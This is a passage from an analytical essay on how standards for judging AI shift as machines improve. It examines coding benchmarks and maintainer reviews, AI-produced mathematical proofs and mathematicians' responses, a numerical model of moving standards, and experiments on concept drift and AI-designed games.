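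Unfair tests made models look worse than they were, and remembered answers made them look better. Retiring the benchmark was therefore a correction, and it is hard to read as an attempt to make AI look weak or strong. OpenAI also had no obvious interest in publicising that its own model had been exposed to the answers.

OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as the replacement lasted less than five months. The benchmark used longer and more realistic tasks, and the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to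 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable and said that some of them tested whether a model could "read maintainers' minds". For 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, by contrast, engineers working for OpenAI most often judged the tests so thin that an incomplete correction could pass.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a sound automatic test shows only that code works. A change to an open-source project must also satisfy a maintainer, who decides what the project accepts. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had maintainers review pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would not have merged, or accepted, about half of the PRs that passed the automatic tests.

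The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. LeadDev adds that the researchers mixed in human-written changes known to be good as a baseline, because maintainers are inconsistent and sometimes reject good work. The figure of one half already allows for this. METR declined to call the result a fundamental limit on what the models could do, because the agents, unlike human contributors, could not read the comments on a rejected change and try again. The study is good evidence that benchmark scores overstated how useful those agents were without supervision, but the agents are now at least a year old.

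FrontierCode builds maintainers' judgement into the score. Lu and colleagues recruited more than twenty developers, who each spent over forty hours per task on projects they maintained. Some of the developers' criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. A solution that passes them all earns a weighted score for further qualities such as readability. FrontierCode also checks that a change leaves unrelated files alone and that any tests the model writes fail on the old, faulty code.

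One task shows how demanding this is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, it used the function for the first line and an older method for the rest. The user would have seen the same text, but the solution failed because, according to the maintainer, the two methods might stop behaving alike if someone later changed the new function. An experienced engineer would recognise this objection as sensible, though a reviewer in a hurry might have accepted the solution.

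When FrontierCode appeared, Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on its fifty hardest tasks, 13.4 per cent, and scored 51.8 per cent on all 150. The newsletter Latent Space compared the lower figure with scores above 50 per cent on tests like SWE-bench, and took it to suggest that coding was much less "solved" than the popular benchmarks implied. Much of that gap came from comparing tasks chosen for difficulty with whole benchmarks.

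Version 2.0 raised the standard again in October, with 43 per cent more blocking criteria, 55 per cent more projects and tasks that require changes to more files. Cognition ran the same models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
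| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Every score fell, although the models had not changed. These six models were within about ten points of each other on version 1.1 and are spread over almost twenty-eight on version 2.0, which makes it easier to tell a strong model from a weaker one. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 49.1 per cent. The maintainers chose the tasks and criteria to be difficult, so these figures do not show that AI fails at half of real programming.

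FrontierCode also sets a higher standard than the name of the quality it measures, mergeability, suggests. In 80 per cent of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, up from 60 per cent in the first version. Cognition's reviewers had often found subtle cases that the accepted code overlooked, and in one task an AI agent found a security hole in it. The company was right not to reward models for copying such mistakes, but some of the human changes that maintainers merged would probably fail its test of mergeability. Lu and colleagues published no scores for human contributors, so nobody can say whether 45 per cent is close to or far below what a good engineer would score working from the same short instructions.

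Those short instructions are another deliberate change. Cognition observes that models now follow long, careful specifications very well, and it wants to see how they handle informal requests. A thorough engineer who is told about a fault in one part of a program also checks similar parts, so a model that repairs only the part mentioned can fail. OpenAI, however, had criticized SWE-bench tasks because their hidden tests checked for things the description left out. The two positions are consistent only if maintainers can separate what a competent person would infer from what nobody could guess. A competent person could infer the matching fault in a neighbouring file, but clearly not the name "get_annotation". The warnings task lies somewhere in between.

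Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, a problem that helped end SWE-bench Verified. But this also means outsiders cannot read the tasks and find flaws, the way they did with SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition's claim that its test misjudges solutions far less often than rival tests therefore rests mainly on its own analysis.

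### Speed, task length and the share of code

Benchmarks measure models working alone, but in 2025 METR tested how AI affected programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

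People who thought AI coding was hype quoted this result widely, but it covers only expert developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI made developers faster. METR considered the new estimate unreliable because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests how much they had come to rely on the tools, but it also removes the comparison needed to measure the gain. The most lasting finding of the 2025 trial may be how badly developers misjudged their own speed, since much of the debate about AI and programming relies on what programmers say about themselves.

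METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Researchers record how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, and a model's horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The hours measure difficulty, and a model may finish a task much faster than a person would. The tasks have answers that researchers can check, so the measure describes coding better than it describes engineering as Cognition uses the word. However, METR also found models improving at tasks that are hard to score, which weakens the case for treating engineering as safe from automation.

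Companies prefer to report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code contributed at the company in September. It added that engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work, and that each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures measure the amount of code, and more code is not always more progress. FrontierCode, for example, penalises changes that are larger than necessary. Anthropic estimated that Claude led a much smaller share of the company's AI research and development, 26 per cent in August.

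Backus published a similar figure in 1958, when FORTRAN produced more than half of the machine instructions at the centres that used it. Compilers now produce nearly all machine instructions, and nobody includes those instructions when counting the code that AI writes. Once a machine takes over a level of programming, people stop calling that level's output code and count only what lies above it. Any successful automation of a level therefore produces a share close to 100 per cent, and that share alone does not show that programmers have nothing left to do. However, a person had worked out every procedure that FORTRAN translated in 1958, while Claude also had to work out the procedure for much of the code in Anthropic's count.

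## Mathematics: from proving theorems to understanding them

When machines took over arithmetic, mathematicians kept the theory behind it, which they established by proof. In 2026 machines began proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Jordan Ellenberg described one possible response in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, which Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes. He observed that many calculations that once counted as research no longer do. If machines took over much of today's research as well, he wrote, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'" Ellenberg meant this as reassurance, but he was also predicting that his own profession would produce the AI effect.

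Mathematicians responded publicly to the results of 2026, so their accounts of their work have dates. Readers can therefore compare what mathematicians said machines lacked with what machines did next.

### The results of 2026 and the replies

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields Medal winner Martin Hairer, published ten questions from their research as a test called First Proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that AI systems had solved six to eight of them across all teams' attempts. Two of the ten already had answers in the literature. The systems also produced a great deal of nonsense, and OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were correct.

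In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, who had left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, took First Proof as a warning. He argued that the real value of mathematics lay in concepts and understanding, but that the profession rewarded theorems. If theorems remained the only work it officially rewarded, he wrote, research mathematicians could lose their livelihoods within a few years.

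In mid-May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 2 June a working group of sixteen published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people signed. The group wrote that proofs give certainty and also explain why a result is true, that named authors take credit and responsibility for results, and that anyone should be able to check an argument without proprietary equipment. In their account, mathematics produces understanding, clarity and judgement as well as results.

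On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten long-open problems. Benjamin Collas was then finishing *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), which argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding. It calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of that work, and argues that AI is driving the effort needed to produce them towards zero. Later that month, Qi Guo's *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) proposed that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce. Mathematicians would still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the result.

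On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A dispute followed over how much of the work people had done. Four days later Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) announced a new organisation whose members promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and can also promise to keep AI out of their core mathematical work. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) counted 1,008 members on 21 October, 654 of them doing research without AI. The association holds that mathematical progress needs human expertise, which people develop through writing and careful thinking.

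OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the papers "the beginning, not the completion".

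Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

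There was no accompanying paper for people to read. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede responded in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* by proposing that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it.

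### Understanding as an old value

The best evidence that mathematicians valued understanding before machines began to beat them at proof comes from William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 and died in 2012. In a 1994 essay that Collas quotes, Thurston replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding. He compared measuring progress in theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Around 2010 he told an anxious undergraduate on MathOverflow, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

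No machine threatened Thurston's profession, and his own reputation rested on theorems. But he had seen that proving theorems quickly could harm a field. He proved his early results on foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly that colleagues advised one another to stay out of the subject, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. He thought that plenty of interesting work remained but that few people still wanted to do it.

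But the profession did not distribute its rewards according to Thurston's view. Bessis quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition and criticism "work for second-rate minds", and notes that Thurston himself felt free to speak because he no longer feared how others would judge him. Bessis himself made his name by settling the classical K(π,1) conjecture for a family of symmetry groups. He considers the definitions that made the solution possible his better work, but he never submitted the paper containing them to a journal.

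Rewarding theorems limited favouritism, because other experts can check a theorem, whereas understanding is difficult to measure. A theorem was also good evidence of understanding, because people could rarely solve a famous problem without inventing useful concepts. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that proof became the main basis for recognition because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale. If a machine can produce a proof without any usable concept, the proof is no longer good evidence of understanding, and a committee that goes on counting theorems will not be measuring what it measured before.

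This makes the revised standard partly a correction. Its advocates are therefore asking the community to change what it honours, and several say so directly. In the July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that became *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said that "we need to decrease the emphasis that our culture places on proof generation". He wanted more credit for exposition, refereeing, publication and what he called canonicalisation, which means finding the right proof of a result that already has one. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise asks mathematicians to give increasing importance to choosing questions and turning the answers into shared understanding.

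In 2026, mathematicians' rewards still lagged far behind their stated values. Early that year a company, Math Inc, used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres into Lean. Volunteers had spent years on the same project for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and many were furious, partly because Mathlib consists of general definitions and results that people can reuse, whereas Math Inc had produced some 200,000 lines that nobody could easily build on. Bessis adds that the company had also taken the credit for being first, which left the volunteers no reward for turning its code into something useful. They would still have had one if mathematicians honoured that work, known as canonicalisation, as much as being first.

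The October release produced a similar conflict. Wang Fang's *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (2026), which relays a report in *Nature*, describes mathematicians complaining that OpenAI had published solutions before they could finish their own. They would have lost little if only understanding mattered, since they could still work out an explanation. Collas makes this point when he separates being first to prove a result from personally coming to understand it. But a doctoral student cannot easily get a job by understanding a result that someone else published first. Buzzard supported quick publication because he thought it wasteful to keep working on a theorem that had already been proved. Mathematicians advising OpenAI had told it not to wait until people had checked or even understood everything.

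Parts of the Leiden Declaration do protect the profession's standing. It recommends that credit and responsibility belong to human beings and never to automated systems. Bachman replies in *The Leiden Declaration* that credit for human contributions will probably be diluted as machines produce more of the proofs, and that none of the recommendations prevents this. The responsibility rule is easier to defend, since somebody has to answer for an error. The credit rule may discourage companies from hiding the human work behind their announcements, but it would deny a machine credit even for a proof it found alone. No improvement in AI could change that, so the rule is not evidence of what machines can or can't do.

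The drafters' concern for understanding is also about more than status. Litt, speaking to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about an August meeting at OpenAI's offices, feared a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". That would be a loss of ability, regardless of what happened to mathematicians' prestige.

### Changing the definition of proof

Thurston said that theorems were not enough. De Toffoli and Duede go further and want to change what counts as a proof. Their reason is that mathematicians could check one another's traditional proofs without trusting anyone, because they understood the arguments, and nobody can do this with 17 million lines of code.

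But mathematicians' earlier statements about proof supported accepting proofs by machine. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each either an axiom or a logical consequence of earlier ones. Mathematicians accepted the definition and boasted that their field dealt in completely objective truth, although hardly any of them wrote proofs that way. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many mathematicians regard formal proof as the gold standard. There was also a precedent from the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians argued intensely over whether journals should admit such proofs, though by Bessis's account there was never much doubt that they would.

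Intelligibility is an old ideal in mathematics, but requiring it before something counts as a proof is new as an official standard. If the Riemann hypothesis had a proof that nobody understood, it would be clearer to say that it has been proved but that nobody yet understands why it holds. Withholding the word "proof" suggests that the theorem might be false, which De Toffoli and Duede's argument about understanding cannot show.

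### Which claims about machines events overtook

People can still value human understanding even if machines prove every theorem, but claims about what machines cannot do can turn out to be false, as several from 2026 did within months.

In September, Matt Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) described colleagues who insisted that AI was overhyped and that they could carry on as before. Baker expected that position to look "hopelessly naïve" soon. The Riemann proof came ten weeks later. Bessis was far less dismissive than those colleagues, but he also underestimated the pace. In the spring he wrote that First Proof's questions were closer to technical lemmas than to serious papers, that an ocean separated the two, and that several more oceans lay between a serious paper and the greatest breakthroughs. He imagined a company producing a 2,000,000-line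 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, but said he did not expect this exact scenario. The actual proof came in less than a year and had more than eight times as many lines.

Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) sorted AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. It listed the Riemann hypothesis as a problem Claude had attempted. That attempt has since succeeded, and the resulting proof is not a counterexample. It is harder to say whether the proof relies only on known techniques until somebody works out its main ideas.

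The complaint that people cannot read AI's proofs has also weakened, although it was true of the file that Alpöge released. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first blamed the lack of a paper on its length of over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this figure was a joke and that he had made the Lean proof longer than necessary. The real length was about 60,000 pages, most of which he said would probably turn out to be unnecessary. A shorter proof may still be hard to understand, but in October Quanta Magazine reported that human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full hypothesis, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

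The year's main results neither refute nor support Collas's claim, made in August, that no system yet chooses which definitions are worth making, because people had posed the famous problems long before and OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems for its October release. Testing the claim would mean asking a model to find a fruitful concept, then waiting to see whether mathematicians built on it. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. In its samples, people put more emphasis than AI did on methods, the limits within which a result holds and the questions that follow from it. A model might write differently, though, if someone asked it for these things.

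Collas says that he would not bet against machines learning to choose definitions, but that someone would still have to recognise a good choice. His argument doesn't depend on machines remaining unable to choose definitions, because he uses "understanding" to mean human understanding from the outset. On that definition, no machine could ever produce the understanding that mathematics aims for, however well it explained a theorem. That is a consistent view of what mathematics is for, but we can't learn from it what machines lack.

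### Guo's subtraction rule applied to an invented paper

To apply the new standard, Guo proposes judging every paper against the same AI baseline, whether or not its author used AI, because nobody can reliably detect hidden use from the prose. A mathematician would get no credit for doing by hand what a standard tool could have done.

Suppose a mathematician notices that two puzzles about networks are related. She defines a property that both involve, proves a theorem about every network with that property, finds a counterexample to a stronger claim, and writes the work up clearly. A committee divides 100 points among these contributions. It then applies Guo's rule using three successive AI models. Model A can write up results and find counterexamples to a stated claim. Model B can also prove the theorem once someone states it. Model C can also propose the definition when someone shows it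 the two puzzles.

| Contribution | Points before subtraction | Left after model A | Left after model B | Left after model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the puzzles are related | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Definition | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Proof | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterexample | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write-up | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 35 | 10 |

The paper's score falls from 70 to 10 even though its text hasn't changed. If model B comes out while the referees are reading, the author loses half her remaining points. The committee could fix the baseline at the submission date, but it would still have to decide which tools are standard. OpenAI's October results came from a model that outsiders could not use, so no referee could have checked what it could reproduce.

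The result also depends on what the committee gives the model. Given the finished definition, model B reproduces the proof, the counterexample and the write-up, which leaves the author 35 points. Given only the two puzzles, it never reaches the theorem and reproduces only the write-up, so the committee subtracts 10 points and the author keeps 90. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) raises this problem for any attempt to divide a paper between people and machines. A person's reformulation may make a machine's lemma possible, and that lemma may make the rest of a human proof possible, so a percentage has no stable meaning unless someone specifies exactly what it measures.

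Guo's rule could also cancel part of the reform that Tao wants. Guo lists the reorganisation of mathematical writing among the strengths of current AI tools, so a committee following his rule might subtract much of the exposition that Tao hopes mathematicians will be rewarded for. An author who spent months making a difficult proof clear would have to show that a model could not have done the same.

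The rule makes sense for some decisions, such as hiring. A university may reasonably ask what a person would contribute that a tool could not, and the answer should change as tools improve. The rule also stops authors from earning more credit by concealing their use of AI. Guo applies it only to judging a paper as a human contribution, and for that purpose he intends the standard to move.

Using the same scores to judge machines would be a mistake. If model C wrote the whole paper after someone pointed out that the puzzles were related, its work would get no points, because the rule subtracts whatever a model can reproduce. A better model would also get none. The rule would in effect apply Larry Tesler's remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The proof is equally difficult in every column of the table, and its score falls from 35 points to zero only because a person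 is no longer needed to find it.

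## When a changed standard is a correction and when it is an error

Guo's rule, if applied to machines, would deny them all credit. Few communities would go that far, but any community can change its verdict on a machine by changing the standard. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes two ways to read the history of AI tests. People may change the standard each time a system passes, to exclude the best systems, or they may improve their tests as they learn what intelligence is. Both happen, so each change needs to be examined separately.

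### A model of passing

Let c(t) be a machine's performance at time t and s(t) the standard at that time, measured on the same scale. The machine passes if c(t) is at least s(t). Suppose the best machines at four successive steps score 40, 60, 80 and 95. Whether each one passes depends on how the standard changes over those steps.

| Standard | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | First pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
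| Fixed at 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | Step 3 |
| Best machine so far, plus 10 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 105 | Never |
| Whatever the best machine scores | 40 | 60 | 80 | 95 | Step 1 |
| Human baseline, rising by 10 a step | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | Not within four steps |
| Human baseline, falling by 10 a step | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | Step 2 |

If the passing score is always 10 points above the best machine's score so far, no machine can ever pass. This is a numerical version of the AI effect. The opposite mistake is to set the passing score at whatever the best machine scores, so that a machine can pass with a 40. A company makes this mistake if it decides after a launch that its product's abilities were the goal all along. Under either standard, the verdict is the same for every possible score, so it gives no information about the machine.

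People can raise a standard repeatedly without making it impossible to meet. Suppose they set each bar 10 points above the last machine's score before testing the next one. If the bars are 50, 70 and 90 and the new machines score 60, 80 and 95, all three pass. The standard becomes impossible only when people raise it after seeing the score and then deny that the machine met the earlier one. A high-jump official who raises the bar after each successful jump still records the jump. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the makers of a well-known reasoning test, sets an end point for its moving standard, which is the day nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

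The model assumes a single scale, but communities often change what they measure as well as how much of it they require. When raters of translations switched from judging single sentences to judging whole articles, the same machine got a worse result. The model can show that such a change changes the verdict on the machine, but not whether the new test is better.

### When the human baseline moves

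Many standards refer to people, as in "better than a radiologist", so the verdict can change when people's abilities change, even if nobody revises the standard. In the last row of the table, a machine that scores 60 passes at the second step, although people could score 70 at the start.

In chess, the baseline rose as the best players improved over the twentieth century. Several recent experiments suggest how a baseline might fall. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 354 people worked on fifteen fraction problems. Of these, 191 could use an AI assistant that already had each solution, while the other 163 worked alone. The first group then lost access to the assistant without warning, and both groups received three more problems. People who had used the assistant did worse on these and persisted less. The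 assistant gave correct answers on request, which made dependence easy, and a single session on fractions is weak evidence about a professional's skill after years of practice.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, about 11 per cent fewer than the 3.86 solved by people who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often. People's scores while they used AI also overestimated what they could do without it. A researcher who measured people with AI and called the result human ability would therefore set the baseline too high.

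The gap can also appear without anyone losing skill. In a small experiment reported in *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), AI help made people more efficient and accurate on several practical tasks, with medium to large effects, but did not change their scores on standard cognitive tests.

"Human level" can therefore refer to at least three numbers. Suppose people score 70 alone before AI arrives, 62 alone after they have come to rely on it, and 90 when they use it. A machine that scores 80 beats the first two scores but not the third. A firm deciding whether to replace staff should compare the machine with the people it could hire now, using their usual tools. Someone who wants to know whether machines have acquired an ability should compare them with a fixed, dated record of unaided people, as Strittmatter and colleagues did when they used one engine to judge chess players of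 every generation.

### How standards shift in individual minds

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in shifting standards when the Go program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players, and they noticed that conversations about it soon turned to what AI could not yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed twenty human traits. They classed ten as shared with AI, including logic, memory and computation, and ten as distinctively human, including humour, morality and relationships. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division, but respondents rated humans as more capable on all twenty traits, even computation, at which machines had been far ahead for decades.

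Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees, and rate how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human traits higher ratings. Their ratings of the traits humans share with AI were not lower, though the researchers had expected them to be. As Santoro put it, "they didn't say logic is less central to human nature". In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, who read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known.

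These results support only part of the AI effect. People gave more weight to abilities that machines lacked, but they did not dismiss the abilities that machines had. Where honour or pay is limited, though, giving more weight to some abilities can reduce the reward for others, just as dismissing them would. Suppose a committee gives logic and personality 5 points each. If it raises personality to 6, logic's share of the total falls from half to about 45 per cent, although nobody has criticised logic. Similarly, many radiologists now stress their work with patients without denying that reading scans takes skill, and this could lower the standing of scan-reading. But the participants were rating human nature, not a machine's performance, so the experiments do not show that people misjudge what machines can do.

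Standards can also drift without any threat to human pride. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50 to 6 per cent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue.

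The drift was hard to prevent. It appeared even in a group of 39 people whom the researchers had told exactly how the number of blue dots would change. In another study, with 91 students, the researchers asked some to answer consistently and offered some of these a chance to win $10 for doing so. The request alone did not help, and adding the prize reduced the drift without removing it. The coefficient measuring the difference from students who saw a constant mix of dots was 22.0 without instructions, 27.8 with the request alone and 15.3 with the request and the prize. The same widening appeared when 48 people judged whether faces were threatening, and when people reviewed 240 research proposals for ethical problems.

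One of the experiments, perhaps the more relevant one for AI, reversed the change. As blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent of the dots shown, 22 students became less willing to call borderline dots blue. By analogy, as impressive feats by machines become common, people may stop counting the borderline ones as impressive. As machine failures become rare, people may also treat small faults as failures. Both changes would raise the standard without anyone intending it. This is an extrapolation, since Levari and colleagues did not test judgements about machines.

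The drift can also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online with 51 people in the analysis, and in one condition told them after each answer whether it was right. When blue dots became rare, people grew stricter about calling a dot blue if they got feedback and looser if they didn't, as the Harvard students had. In a pilot study, the shift was 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and 0.6 without. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had done the task with feedback first did not become looser without it.

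This strictness can be dangerous for people looking for rare errors. Lyu and colleagues cite a simulated baggage check in which people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing them fell from 50 to 2 per cent. If people checking a good machine's work keep learning that their suspicions were wrong, they might miss real errors for the same reason and then overrate the machine. Rare machine errors could therefore make people too harsh or too lenient, depending partly on what they learn about their own mistakes.

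Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, review other limits on the finding. Levari reported in 2022 that the drift shrank or disappeared when the rare category also gained more extreme examples, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. Social expectations matter too, because the effect appeared when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's.

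Professions differ from these experimental groups in ways that could make drift slower or faster. The participants were mostly students and online workers who judged one item after another, alone and with little at stake. Professional bodies argue in public for years and write their standards down, as ISO did for translation, so anyone can compare the old version with the new. Professionals also have incomes and reputations to protect, which gives them a motive to change a standard that people judging dots lack. Since drift occurs even without a motive, a changed standard does not prove self-interest, and a sincere profession's standard may still have changed. The experiments can't show whether a particular profession's new standard is wrong, because whether a borderline dot is blue has no objectively correct answer, whereas a biopsy can often show whether a radiologist was right about a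 scan.

### A market test of human taste

Members of automated professions often say that machines can do routine work but people will still be better at knowing what other people want. Programmers make a version of this claim when they say their real skill is deciding what to build. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the claim in an experimental market for simple computer games with 1,025 people in the United States.

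In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started each one from a plain version of a familiar game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions to improve it. They could play each version before asking for changes. For comparison, another AI model wrote one set of instructions for the same agent, without testing the game or revising anything. Because the same agent wrote all the code, the comparison was about who had better ideas. In a second study, 180 people from creative occupations designed games under the same rules. In a third, 549 new people only bought games.

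Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version. Their stated prices determined the designers' bonuses, so both sides had money at stake. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for a game the AI had designed and 37 cents for one a person had designed. They also offered less for professionals' games than for the AI's, by 0.16 standard deviations. Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative than both amateurs' and professionals' games. The AI's instructions averaged 235 words, compared with 89 for professionals and 60 for amateurs, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI may have done better partly by producing more ideas.

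The human designers did not expect this. Before seeing the AI's attempt, amateurs predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. After reading the AI's idea, but before playing its game, both groups expected the AI to win. They did not defend their earlier predictions by redefining a good game, which would have been difficult in this experiment because the buyers had set the standard and the designers had already stated their predictions.

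In this market, telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed a game had no detectable effect, although some people hope that buyers will pay more for human work even when it is no better. The AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know the designer and 6.0 cents when they did. Buyers who did not know could not tell the AI's games from human ones.

Watching the AI also changed the human baseline. Designers who had seen the AI work later made games that buyers rated as more creative and polished, though the increase in price was not statistically significant. The designers felt slightly less proud of their games.

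The experiment is strong evidence against a general human advantage in taste, but it covers games made in minutes and played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann expect the result to extend to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs. They are less sure about markets that a few stars dominate, such as books and music, or about scientific research.

### Three tests of a revised standard

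Three questions help to distinguish a correction from an error, whether the standard has gone up or down.

The timing test is whether people stated the standard before the machine succeeded. If they did, the standard can't be a reaction to the result. IBM's customers, for example, had made clear before FORTRAN existed that they would not accept slow programs. A standard that appears only afterwards deserves suspicion but may still be right. A machine's success can expose an unnoticed weakness in the old test, as Microsoft's claim of parity in translation did.

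People should also apply the same standard to humans and machines. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, found that people liked the same artwork less and saw it as less creative when it was labelled as made by AI. The difference was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Since the artwork was identical, its quality can't explain the lower rating. Someone may reasonably value a picture more because a person made it, but that is a judgement about its origin. The game buyers did not show this bias, perhaps because they were buying something to play and not judging art. Bias can also favour machines. An agency that accepts invented sentences from a machine but would dismiss a translator for them has lowered its standard for the machine alone.

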